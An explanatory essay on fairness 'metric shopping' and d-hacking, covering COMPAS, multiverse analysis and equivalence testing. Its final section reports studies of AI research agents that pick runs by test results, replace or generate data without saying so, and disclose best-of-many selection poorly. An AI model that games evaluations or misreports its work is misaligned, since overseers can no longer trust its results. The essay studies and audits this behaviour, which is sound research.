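Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS and now trades as Equivant, replied with a 37-page critique. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* argues that the reporters focused on statistics that did not account for the different base rates, and so wrongly concluded that the test was racially biased. The company's own standard was predictive parity. ProPublica reported that Northpointe considered the test unbiased because it was equally predictive for both groups, and that the company described the difference in errors as "a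 natural consequence" of applying unbiased scoring rules to groups with different distributions of scores.

Northpointe could also cite how well the scores ranked people. In its earlier study, the score ranked pairs of defendants correctly by risk 69% of the time for white defendants and 67% for Black defendants. ProPublica's figures were lower but closer together, at 62.5% and 62.3%.

Both sides were describing the same predictions. On ProPublica's counts, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, COMPAS passes predictive parity but fails equal opportunity and equalised odds. It also fails demographic parity, because it labelled 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants as higher risk.

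Chouldechova's identity shows how much of the difference in false positive rates follows from the base rates. The odds of reoffending were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. If precision and the true positive rate had been equal across the groups, the false positive rate would also have been 1.63 times as high. The actual ratio was 1.91 because COMPAS identified a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended, an effect partly offset by its slightly higher precision for Black defendants. Northpointe was right that equal precision makes some difference in error rates unavoidable when base rates differ, but the base rates do not account for the whole difference.

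Northpointe also objected to the threshold, saying that combining medium and high scores inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the company had told agencies in its user guide to take an interest in both, and that the disparity was starker when only high scores counted. At that higher threshold, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The ratio between them rose from about 2 to about 3, but the difference fell from 21 points to 11. Each side could therefore have claimed that the higher threshold supported its case, depending on whether it measured the gap as a ratio or a difference.

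ProPublica's replies also show how easily people confuse the criteria. In one reply, ProPublica wrote that 45% of Black defendants labelled higher risk were misclassified, compared with 23% of comparable white defendants. Those are the percentages of non-reoffenders who were labelled higher risk. Among defendants labelled higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so the misclassification rate was higher for white defendants. In its technical response, ProPublica likewise claimed that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores, which contradicts the precision figures in its original analysis.

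A later reanalysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), reports that a mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year dataset raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which ProPublica preferred, but it had a larger effect on precision, which Northpointe preferred. If the error rates stay the same, correcting the reoffending rate lowers overall precision from 61% to about 52%.

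By the end of 2016, four research groups had independently concluded that no score could meet both sides' criteria when arrest rates differed. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that Chouldechova also reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often for Black and white defendants. Precision stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. The gap grew from 4 points to 10, so the scores would have failed Northpointe's criterion at a 5-point tolerance.

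Meding and Hagendorff call the dispute arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but add that nobody can assert that either side did it intentionally. The second statement fits the evidence better. Metric shopping depends on leaving out unwelcome results, but ProPublica published the precision figures that Northpointe later used. ProPublica's method followed a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, which found that a different risk score wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans and 27.7% of white people as high risk. Northpointe said it had designed COMPAS to be equally accurate for both groups.

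An earlier example or a stated design goal does not rule out that an analyst chose a criterion for its result, because analysts can also choose among precedents. But each side in the COMPAS dispute had a reason for its criterion that did not depend on winning the dispute, and philosophers still disagree about who was right. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, for instance, argues that calibration is not necessary for fairness, because people do not think its absence makes ordinary hiring decisions unfair. COMPAS is good evidence that the criteria conflict in practice, but it does not show that anybody chose a criterion for the result it gave.

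### Why corrections for p-hacking do not solve the problem

The standard remedy for p-hacking is to demand stronger evidence when there are more tests. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. A larger sample or a repeat of the study also tends to expose a false result.

These remedies don't help with Model 1, because its result isn't due to chance. The lender could test ten million applicants and still find equal precision, equal true positive rates and a 30-point gap in selection rates. The mistake is to treat a true statement about precision as proof that the model is fair by every criterion.

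Meding and Hagendorff point out that the right statistical test depends on how the data are distributed, so a statistician can show that a researcher used the wrong one. It isn't possible to show in the same way that a developer should have used demographic parity rather than predictive parity, because that depends on what the decisions are for and whom errors would harm. In the other form of fairness hacking they describe, the analyst keeps one metric and varies the groups. This is closer to p-hacking, and corrections are more useful there.

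Correcting for multiple tests can even help a developer who wants to find no gap. Suppose the lender tests Model 1 on only 100 applicants from each group. The model wrongly approves 10 of the 50 applicants in A who would default and 4 of the 80 in B, so the gap in false positive rates is still 15 points. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 27.1 points, which is evidence of a real gap. If the developer tests five criteria and applies the Bonferroni correction, the interval widens to between −0.9 and 30.9 points. Because this interval includes zero, the developer can report no significant difference. The model now looks fairer only because the developer tested more criteria and applied a correction that statisticians recommend.

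Confidence intervals are still worth reporting, but when a developer claims that a gap is absent, evaluators can test the claim by checking whether the whole interval lies within the tolerance. An interval that reaches 30.9 points does not support a claim that the gap is below 5 points.

### Does it matter whether the developer meant to mislead?

Meding and Hagendorff describe fairness hacking as malicious, and intent does matter when assigning blame. They suggest that the motive may be commercial or social pressure to present a model as unbiased. However, a developer can arrive at a favourable criterion in good faith. The developer of Model 1 might see it fail demographic parity and remember that even a perfect model can fail that criterion. When it fails equalised odds, the developer might reason that applicants in B who would default have no real complaint about being refused loans. The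 model then passes predictive parity, and the developer stops looking. Both objections are reasonable, but the developer might never have raised them if the model had passed the first two criteria.

Choosing the criterion after seeing the scores makes a reported pass less informative, and by the same amount whether the developer was dishonest or merely selective. In an invented example, half of all models are acceptable by the standard that suits their use. Acceptable models pass any given criterion 45% of the time and unacceptable ones 15% of the time, which gives the same 30% overall as before. If the developer fixed one criterion in advance, a pass raises the probability that the model is acceptable from 50% to 75%. If the developer tries five criteria and reports one that the model passes, the probability rises only to 63%, assuming that the five results are independent within each kind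 of model.

### When results give a good reason to change the criterion

Changing the criterion after seeing results is sometimes justified, because results can reveal a problem that the original criterion missed. Suppose a lender decides in advance to use demographic parity and predictive parity. Model 3 from the previous section passes both, but the full results show that applicants who would repay are far less likely to get a loan in A than in B. If the lender ignored this because it had committed to other criteria, it would harm the applicants in A who would repay.

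Criteria also rest on assumptions that data can support or undermine. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) notes that different ways of making a model fair have different assumptions and outcomes. Equalised odds, for example, is useful only if the recorded outcomes are reasonably accurate. If a lender discovered that its records wrongly listed many people in one group as defaulters, it would have good reason to stop relying on error rates, even though it had chosen them beforehand.

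This objection shows that the timing of a change cannot prove metric shopping. But an evaluator can check how the two examples differ from the typical case. In the Model 3 example, the new criterion makes the model look worse, so the developer gains nothing by adopting it. In the example of faulty records, the problem with the data would be an equally good reason to change the criterion if the model had passed equalised odds. A change deserves more suspicion when it turns a failure into a pass and the only new information is the failure.

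Meding and Hagendorff doubt that reporting every metric avoids the problem. They argue that different metrics express different views of fairness, so a full list can contain contradictions, and that developers should report only the metrics they can justify, for example with a theory of justice. They acknowledge that a full list can reveal hidden moral assumptions, and say that developers who publish one should explain why they dismissed some of the results. *Embracing Contradiction* likewise favours engaging openly with conflicts between metrics of the same concept, which it calls "intra-concept inconsistency".

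A long list of metrics without explanations would also let supporters and critics each quote the one that suited them. A developer who changes the criterion can instead report the original and new criteria, the model's results on both, and the reason for the change. Preregistration permits such changes as long as the developer discloses them. For Model 1, the lender might report that it had planned to use demographic parity, found a 30-point gap, and now considers predictive parity more suitable for lending. Readers would then know about the gap even if they rejected the lender's argument.

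## Choices of group, test data and model that change the score under one criterion

A lender that commits to equal opportunity before any testing must still decide which groups to compare, whether to merge the small ones, which applicants to leave out, where to set the threshold, what data to test on, and which of several equally accurate models to put forward. Each of these decisions can change the score while the criterion stays the same.

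Model 1 approves 80% of would-be repayers in both groups. Suppose group B consists of two smaller groups, B1 and B2. B1 contains 150 would-be repayers, of whom the model approves 135 (90%), and B2 contains 50, of whom it approves 25 (50%). Together they account for the 160 approvals out of 200 in the original table. If the lender merges B1 and B2, the gap in true positive rates is zero. If it keeps all three groups separate, the largest gap is 40 points. If it drops B2 for being too small, the gap is 10 points.

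### Comparing many groups under one criterion

Meding and Hagendorff use the term intra-metric fairness hacking for adding or removing the attributes, such as age or marital status, that divide people into groups. To show that chance alone makes this possible, they simulated 100 people and an algorithm that was right 75% of the time, then randomly assigned each person 1,000 yes/no attributes. Although none of the attributes was related to the algorithm's errors, the measured gaps between groups were spread on both sides of zero.

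With about 50 people on each side of an attribute, a gap in error rates must exceed roughly 17 points before its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and about 50 of the 1,000 attributes should pass that threshold by chance. A critic could pick one of them and allege bias, while a company could pick an attribute with a gap near zero and report no bias. The Bonferroni correction guards against the critic's tactic by raising the threshold to about 35 points, but a real gap of 30 points would then not count as significant.

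Meding and Hagendorff repeated the exercise on the medical survey data described in the previous section, using all 134 yes/no attributes in it. For race, they give the following gaps and intervals, in percentage points:

| Metric | Gap | 95% interval | Interval corrected for 134 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
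| Demographic parity | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

All three intervals exclude zero before correcting for 134 attributes, but only the demographic parity interval does afterwards. The text of the preprint instead lists error rate as the metric that stays significant. This looks like a slip, because the correction makes each interval about 1.8 times as wide, which is just enough for the error rate interval to include zero.

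The need to correct for multiple testing, which Meding and Hagendorff infer from these results, depends on how the analyst came to look at race. An analyst who searched 134 attributes and settled on race needs the correction, but one who set out to study race does not, because the gap for widowed people has no bearing on that question. A company that hopes to find no gap could exploit the correction by adding attributes that nobody asked about, just as it could by adding criteria. Evidence for Action (2024), a research programme of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, warns that such corrections raise the risk of dismissing real associations as chance, which it considers a particular concern in health equity research.

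Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing the attributes before the analysis, based on ethical principles and regulation, and labelling any wider search as exploratory. This determines how many tests the correction for multiple comparisons must cover, but leaves open how to divide an attribute such as race into groups, which can matter more.

### Running every combination of choices

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured how far such decisions can move a score. They adapted multiverse analysis, a method that psychologists developed after many published findings failed to replicate. The analyst lists the plausible options for each decision that goes into a result, then runs the analysis for every combination, which produces a distribution of results instead of a single number.

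The case study used US census data to predict whether people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. The criterion was always equalised odds and the attribute always race, which the data divide into nine categories. The score was the largest gap between any two groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Simson and colleagues varied three decisions that affect only the evaluation. The analyst could keep the nine racial categories separate or compare white people with everyone else. If the developer had dropped any groups from training, the analyst could keep them in the test data or drop them there too. The analyst could also test on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles or US citizens. These choices give 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to evaluate a finished model without changing its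 predictions. The researchers applied all 28 to 61,440 models. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart.

One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 on the full test data with all nine categories separate. Dropping the two smallest groups, which made up 0.33% of the training data, roughly halved the score. Merging all the minority groups lowered it to 0.02. Simson and colleagues write that this model can reach a perfect 0, but the lowest of the 28 scores they print for it is 0.02. With the categories kept separate and no group dropped, the score ranged from 0.38 to 1.00 depending on the subset of the test data used.

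Merging groups hides gaps, as combining B1 and B2 does, but the high scores may be unreliable too. If a test set contains only one insured person from some racial category, that category's true positive rate is either 0% or 100%, and a single wrong prediction can push the score close to 1. Some of the spread is therefore probably noise from tiny groups. Both a score of 1.00 on a small subset and a score of 0.02 after merging are weak evidence of how the model treats each group.

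The 28 options also include some that a careful evaluator would reject, and Simson and colleagues strongly discourage dropping groups. Their result, from one dataset, therefore shows how far a developer could shift the score if nobody checked the evaluation. The choices that reasonable analysts disagree about may shift it far less.

The 61,440 models came from every combination of nine earlier decisions, including which features to use, how to group ages and where to set the threshold. When all the models were evaluated in the same way, their scores covered the full range from 0 to 1. The way the developer split the data into training and test sets had the largest influence, explaining 38% of the variation, and its interaction with the threshold explained another 31%. For models that classed only the lowest-scoring 10% of people as uninsured, the average score was 0.99 when the split balanced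 the share of insured people between the two sets, and between 0.21 and 0.25 otherwise. Simson and colleagues call the split's influence surprising, but they got similar results when they repeated the analysis with five random seeds, so one unlucky split does not explain it.

A full multiverse analysis takes a lot of computation, but a random 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the most influential decisions. Evaluating a finished model in 28 ways needs no retraining, so a customer or regulator could reasonably ask for it. Simson and colleagues recommend publishing every result and warn against using the method to find the most favourable evaluation, which a developer could do by running the analysis privately.

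### Searching for the fairest model

In the insurance study, most of the models were about equally accurate, yet their fairness scores differed widely. A developer can therefore look for a fairer model without losing much accuracy, and US discrimination law gives a reason to do so. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a company can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a protected group, even if the practice has a business justification, when a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

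A developer who tries many models and picks the one with the smallest gap on the test sample may have picked one whose gap is small there by chance. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) calls this discrimination hacking, or d-hacking. Suppose the lender trains ten equally accurate models, each with a true gap in selection rates of 10 points, and tests them on about 300 people per group. The measured gaps will typically differ from the true gap by about 4 points. If these errors are independent, the smallest of the ten measured gaps will average about 4 points, although the chosen model will still have a 10-point gap in use. In practice the effect is smaller, because the errors tend to be correlated when models are tested on the same people.

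Black and colleagues trained four types of model on Boston mortgage records and on a German credit dataset, using Fairlearn to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. They repeated this with ten random splits into training and test data. On the mortgage records, logistic regression had the largest average gap, at 20.1 points, while the other types averaged between 9 and 11. But on its best split, its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A developer who reported only that split could make logistic regression look like the fairest type.

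On the German data, the gap for logistic regression averaged 9.2 points across splits but was only 0.8 on the best one. The ranking of the four model types means less there, because their averages all lay between 8.1 and 9.2 points. The experiment also doesn't show how much of each improvement was luck. Each split produced a new model as well as a new test sample, so the model from the best split may have been fairer than the average. Testing that model on more data would have shown whether it was.

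Their second experiment did test trained models on further data, from a different population. Black and colleagues trained and tested models in one place, then applied them in another as a stand-in for real use. The gaps in selection rates, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Model type | Boston (tested) | More rural area nearby (used) | California (tested) | Tennessee (used) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
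| Decision tree | 6.8 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| Logistic regression | 8.7 | 30.6 | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| Random forest | 1.0 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| Support vector machine | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 11.5 |

The Boston models used mortgage records, and the California models predicted income from census data. In all eight cases, the gap was larger in the new place. The model that looked fairest in testing was also no longer the fairest in use, but this is weaker evidence than the size of the increases, because the top two models in each test were almost tied. The California support vector machine's gap would be within a 5-point tolerance in California but exceed it by more than 6 points in Tennessee.

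Black and colleagues propose that developers treat fairness scores as carefully as they already treat accuracy. At a minimum, this means averaging the score over several splits and reporting confidence intervals. Developers can also combine many slightly different models into one, which makes predictions more stable, though researchers have mostly tested this for accuracy. For products used in many settings, Black and colleagues want vendors to give customers a simple tool to check fairness on their own data. They also propose that developers record every analysis, register their tests in advance, and let a regulator run tests on data the developers have not seen.

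US courts usually expect people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is substantial and unlikely to be due to chance. Black and colleagues argue that a company claiming its model is fair should likewise have to prove that its result is robust. An ordinary significance test instead puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges a gap, because it assumes there is none until the data show one.

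### Why small samples favour the developer

A small test sample helps a developer who hopes to find no significant difference between groups. With 1,000 applicants per group, the 95% confidence interval for Model 1's 15-point gap in false positive rates runs from about 11 to 19 points, which excludes zero. With 50 applicants per group and the same rates, it runs from about −2 to 32 points. Because this interval includes zero, the developer can report that the test found no significant difference, although the data are compatible with a gap of 30 points.

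A developer who samples only 50 applicants from each group has about a 60% chance of finding no significant gap in Model 1, even if the calculation is correct. A developer can also miss a gap unintentionally when a group is small, and small groups are often the ones a fairness test is meant to protect.

*Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction* honestly reports an inconclusive comparison of a model's error rates for disabled students and other students. The model predicts which students will withdraw from a course. Among students who did not withdraw, it wrongly flagged 8.6% of disabled students and 6.3% of others, a gap of 2.3 points with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 6.1. For the gap in true positive rates, the interval ran from −5.0 to 13.6. The paper describes these differences as less certain than the gap in alert rates, whose interval excluded zero.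 Neither interval would support a claim that the error rates are equal to within 5 points.

### Testing for evidence that the gap is small

Equivalence testing instead presumes that the gap is too large until the developer shows that the true gap lies within a tolerance set in advance, called the equivalence margin. Medical researchers use the method to show that two treatments work equally well, and *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) applies it to predictive models in cancer care.

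The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests. With a margin of 5 points, one test must rule out a gap of −5 points or lower, and the other must rule out a gap of 5 points or higher. If each test uses a 5% significance level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and 5 points. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

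Model 1 fails this test with either sample. Its 90% interval runs from about 12 to 18 points with 1,000 applicants per group, and from about 1 to 29 points with 50. Collecting less data no longer helps the developer, because a wider interval is harder to fit inside the margin.

A model that treats the groups equally can still fail. Model 2 has a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. With 50 applicants per group, it would fail even if the measured gap were exactly zero, because the interval would extend about 17 points in each direction. With 1,000 per group, it would pass only about 42% of the time because of sampling error. The lender would need about 1,800 applicants per group to give it an 80% chance of passing.

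Watson and colleagues express the margin as a ratio between groups, from 0.80 to 1.25, following the four-fifths rule. Suppose a quarter of patients belong to the disadvantaged group, a quarter have the disease, and the model detects 75% of cases in each group. A study would then need about 1,200 patients for an 80% chance of showing that the groups' true positive rates are equal within this margin. If only 1% of patients had the disease, the study would need about 30,700.

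A developer who reports a ratio can also choose between detection rates and miss rates, which describe the same predictions. If a model detects 75% of cases in one group and 90% in the other, the ratio is 0.83, which is inside the margin. The same model misses 25% of cases in one group and 10% in the other, and that ratio is 2.5, far outside the margin. Watson and colleagues calculate that one study of 4,230 colorectal cancer patients had enough data to establish equal detection rates but almost no chance of establishing equal miss rates. The difference between the groups is 15 percentage points for either rate, so reporting the difference instead of the ratio avoids the problem.

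Watson and colleagues stress that the margin should come from an ethical and clinical judgement. They use the four-fifths rule only to make their results comparable with other work. Developers must also set the margin before they see the results, as with any tolerance.

Even when the margin is fixed in advance, equivalence testing gives developers a new reason to merge small groups, because larger groups produce narrower confidence intervals. B2 has only 50 would-be repayers, too few to establish equivalence within 5 points at any realistic approval rate. Merging B1 and B2 raises the number to 200. A larger sample with the same rates could pass the test even though the model still rejected half of the would-be repayers in B2.

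## How automated research systems choose which metrics and runs to report

A research agent can choose the metric, the test data and the model before anyone reads its report. Whether a choice biases the reported score depends mainly on what the agent has seen when it makes that choice. If an agent settles on equal opportunity before it trains a model, that model's results cannot influence the choice, but an agent that compares ten finished models on the test data can base its choice on their results.

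### What a research agent has seen at each stage

Luo and colleagues ran their experiments on two open-source research agents that use large language models (LLMs) to write text and code. One, *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025), starts from a human's research idea. LLMs acting as a PhD student and a postdoc agree on a plan that names the models, datasets and steps. Another pair prepares the data, and then a module called mle-solver writes, runs and revises the experiment code.

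In Agent Laboratory, each time the code runs successfully, an LLM is given the plan, the code and the output, and scores from 0 to 1 how well the code carries out the plan. The system keeps the highest-scoring programs, revises them further and prompts an LLM to reflect on how to raise the score. A final module writes the report and edits it in response to an automated review. These automated reviews can be more favourable than human ones. They gave Agent Laboratory's papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave them 3.8.

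The second system, *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), also generates the research idea. Its experiments have four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. In each stage, the system tries many variants of the code, arranged in a tree where each new variant revises or repairs an earlier one. An LLM compares the variants' performance metrics, training progress and plots, and picks the best one as the starting point for the next stage.

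| Stage | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 | Has the system seen its own results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Agrees on models, datasets and steps | Writes an idea file with an evaluation plan | No |
| Run | Writes and revises one program at a time or in small batches | Runs several variants in parallel | Yes, from earlier runs |
| Score candidates | An LLM gives each program a score | An LLM compares the variants and picks one | Yes |
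| Write up | Drafts the report and edits it after automated review | Drafts the report, then revises it | Yes |

Agent Laboratory usually chooses the metric during planning, and the papers from The AI Scientist v2 generally follow the evaluation plan in the idea file. Both systems choose among runs later, when the results are available.

### Two accuracy measures that disagree

Luo and colleagues tested metric choice on a task they invented, so that the LLMs could not have seen it in training. The task has two equally good metrics, so a system has no legitimate reason to prefer one. In it, a model reads a sequence of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours, and decides whether the sequence obeys a hidden rule. A rule might require the fourth symbol to be red and the number of squares to be even.

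The two metrics are weighted versions of accuracy. Shape-weighted accuracy (SWA) gives a sequence more weight if it contains more distinct shapes. If $C_s(S_i)$ is the number of distinct shapes in sequence $S_i$, then

$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\text{sum of } C_s(S_i) \text{ over correctly classified sequences}}{\text{sum of } C_s(S_i) \text{ over all sequences}}$$

Colour-weighted accuracy (CWA) does the same with distinct colours. Suppose a model correctly classifies a sequence with four shapes and one colour, but misclassifies another with one shape and four colours. Its SWA is 4/5, or 80%, and its CWA is 1/5, or 20%.

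The two metrics were nearly equal on clean data. The researchers made them differ by adding wrong labels to the test data only. In the shape-flip setting, they reversed the labels of 30% of the sequences that had all four shapes, which lowers SWA more than CWA. In the colour-flip setting, they did the same to sequences with all four colours, which lowers CWA more.

The systems were also given 70% as the best previous result to beat. With shape-flip noise, a simple baseline scored 71.5% on CWA and 68.0% on SWA, so the choice of metric could determine whether a new method appeared to beat the previous best. With colour-flip noise, the baseline scored 61.6% on CWA and 66.6% on SWA, both below 70%.

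Luo and colleagues varied which metric the prompt named first and ran each system ten times in every setting. They counted how many runs used SWA, CWA, both or neither:

| Named first | Lower metric on the test data | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWA | SWA | 10 SWA only | 2 SWA only, 5 both, 3 neither |
| SWA | CWA | 10 SWA only | 4 both, 6 neither |
| CWA | SWA | 10 both | 6 both, 4 neither |
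| CWA | CWA | 3 SWA only, 7 both | 7 both, 3 neither |

The researchers found no evidence that either system deliberately reported the more favourable metric. The clearest support is that Agent Laboratory used only SWA in all 20 runs that named it first, including the ten in which SWA was lower than CWA. It made this choice while planning, before it had any test results, according to the logs. CWA was the higher metric in 20 runs of each system, and neither system ever reported it alone.

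The results in one condition fit metric shopping. When the prompt named CWA first, Agent Laboratory reported SWA alone in three of the ten runs in which SWA was higher and in none of the ten in which it was lower. However, even if the noise had no effect on the choice, there would be about a one in ten chance that all three came from the runs in which SWA was higher. The reassuring results also come from small samples. A system that reports only the higher metric up to about 14% of the time could still produce zero cases in 20 runs.

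The AI Scientist v2 used neither SWA nor CWA in 16 of its 40 runs. It instead reported metrics such as the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, or the training loss, which measures error on the training data. The phrase "metrics like" CWA and SWA in the prompt may have encouraged this, although the prompt also required final test results on the metrics provided. Some substitutes could have made a method look better, since the training data contained no wrong labels. Luo and colleagues do not report the substitutes' values, so their finding of no favourable selection applies only to the choice between SWA and CWA.

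An order effect can produce a favourable report even if the agent never looks at the results. Suppose a user asks an agent to check the lender's Model 1 for equal opportunity and demographic parity, and the agent reports only the criterion named first. Model 1 passes equal opportunity, so the report is favourable. If the user had named demographic parity first, the report would have shown a 30-point gap. A user who knew this could exploit it by starting with the criterion the model was likely to pass.

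### Choosing datasets before running anything

Luo and colleagues tested how the systems choose datasets by giving them 20 versions of the symbol task, ranging from easy to extremely hard. They hid the difficulty levels, gave the datasets random names and shuffled their order in every run. In the prompt, they asked the systems to choose four datasets and listed the best previous score on each. These scores were higher for the easier datasets.

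Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it chose the first four on the list. Random selection would pick those four about once in 4,845 attempts. With the previous scores removed from the prompt, the share was still 79.6%, so those scores had little effect on the choice.

The AI Scientist v2, by contrast, made 47.1% of its dataset choices from the easiest of the five difficulty levels when the prompt included previous scores. Without those scores, the share was 18.0%, close to the 20% expected from an even spread. These figures cover only the research ideas that named a dataset, about a third of the 1,000 in each condition.

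The system made these choices before running any experiments. A choice made before the results are known can therefore still be favourable if the system can predict them from the available information. The same could happen with fairness criteria, because an agent that knows base rates differ between groups of loan applicants can predict, without training a model, that a highly accurate one will fail demographic parity.

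Both systems also sometimes replaced the data they were supposed to use. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels to check whether the systems trained on the test data. A model that had not done so should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. The researchers found that neither system had trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. In those runs, it had used a subset of the supplied data or generated new data, and its papers sometimes did not mention this.

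### Selecting runs by their test results

Machine learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit a model to the training data, compare versions of it on the validation data, and use the test data once to estimate how well the final version will perform. If they compare many versions on the test data and report the best score, the estimate tends to be too high.

Luo and colleagues found that the scoring steps of both systems had access to test results. To measure how much those results mattered, they ran 20 research projects with each system and took five candidates from each project's logs, whose ranking was the same on training, validation and test performance. In the control condition, they gave these candidates to the system's scoring step unchanged. In the manipulated condition, they reversed only the test results, so that the candidate with the best training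 and validation results had the worst test result. They repeated each selection ten times, which made 200 trials per condition for each system.

| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, control | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, control | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
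| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate that was worst on training and validation in 49% of trials, up from none in the control. Agent Laboratory's rate rose less, from 1% to 10%, and it still chose the best candidate on training and validation most often. These shifts suggest that test results influenced the choices, because a scoring step that ignored them would have chosen the same way under both conditions.

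Each project contributed ten of the 200 trials, so the trials are not fully independent, and the very small p-values that Luo and colleagues report exaggerate the certainty. The shift for The AI Scientist v2 is too large for this to matter much. A more important limit is that the reversed candidates are unnatural. In ordinary research, a model that does well on validation data usually does well on test data too, so choosing by test results will often select the same model as choosing by validation results. The experiment shows that test results influence the choice, but not how much they inflate the scores in a typical paper.

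An agent's scoring step can cause d-hacking automatically, and it could inflate a fairness score more than an accuracy score. Suppose an agent has five equally good lending models with error rates like Model 1's, tests each on 1,000 applicants per group, and picks the best result. If the sampling errors are independent, the highest of the five accuracy scores will be about 0.9 points too high on average. If each model's true gap in true positive rates is 10 points, the smallest of the five measured gaps will average about 6 points. The gap is measured less precisely because it depends only on the 500 applicants in A and 200 in B who would repay, whereas the accuracy score uses all 2,000.

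At the end of each stage, The AI Scientist v2 repeats the selected experiment with different random seeds and reports the mean and standard deviation. This should expose a score that was due to a lucky seed. If every repeat uses the same test data, however, the repeats cannot show whether the score was due to a lucky test sample. They also don't correct a poorly chosen metric.

### Arbitrary choice, results-driven choice and deception

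In the experiments, Agent Laboratory's choice of metric was largely arbitrary, because it changed with the order of two names in the prompt. The choice of runs was driven by the test results, because it changed when the researchers altered only those results. Neither finding establishes deception. An evaluator could tell the two problems apart in the same way, by first reordering the options with the results fixed, then changing the results with the order fixed.

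Calling a biased report deceptive would require evidence that the system chose a result in order to mislead the reader. A scoring step that receives test results and selects high ones can bias a report without any such intent. Changing what information that step receives can therefore correct much of the bias, whereas an agent that was trying to mislead might find another way.

Some later evidence is harder to explain as a side effect of the scoring step. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) summarises InnovationEval, a study by the research organisation Epoch AI in which agents ran many almost identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. When Epoch AI removed the selection that fell outside the task, little of the claimed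 improvement remained. Knowing about the selection and disclosing it poorly is closer to deception than anything Luo and colleagues found, but it doesn't establish that the agents meant to mislead anyone.

Many wrong numbers in agents' papers may simply be mix-ups. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims from 18 papers that agents had written on open scientific problems. About four-fifths of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run from the one the paper named. The rest had no source in the files. The study covers only one benchmark and does not establish that these mix-ups favoured the agents' methods. In a fairness report, the same kind of error could attribute one model's gap to another, and checking that the number appears somewhere in the output would not catch it.

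Some evidence also counts against a general preference for good news. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers and reviewed all the code and LLM calls. They expected the agents to drift towards marketable claims, but the agents dropped such claims in favour of negative results. Some collaborators thought that the agents had settled on a negative result too early, and compared this to reward hacking, or earning a good score without doing what the task intended. Although The AI Scientist v2 selects the best run, its first paper to pass peer review was a workshop paper reporting that a proposed training method brought no significant improvement.

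### Newer systems and the missing fairness experiment

Luo and colleagues tested only two systems, and the models those systems used are now old. They replaced the coding model in The AI Scientist v2 with OpenAI's o3-mini because the original, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was no longer available. Agents have improved quickly since then. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on internal research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. A more capable agent might stick more closely to the metrics in the prompt, but it might also be better at predicting which metric will look good. Nobody appears to have published a replication with 2026 models.

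Many newer systems still select by results. *EvoScientist* (2026) describes an agent that keeps the best-performing code at each of four stages. In *Discovering Crystal Structure Prediction Algorithms with an AI Co-Scientist* (2026), the agent compares candidates on a validation metric, which leaves the test data free for a fair final estimate. Readers need to know how many candidates a system tried and how it chose among them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that 67% of 24 systems reported this. Only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces that would help others check what was reported.

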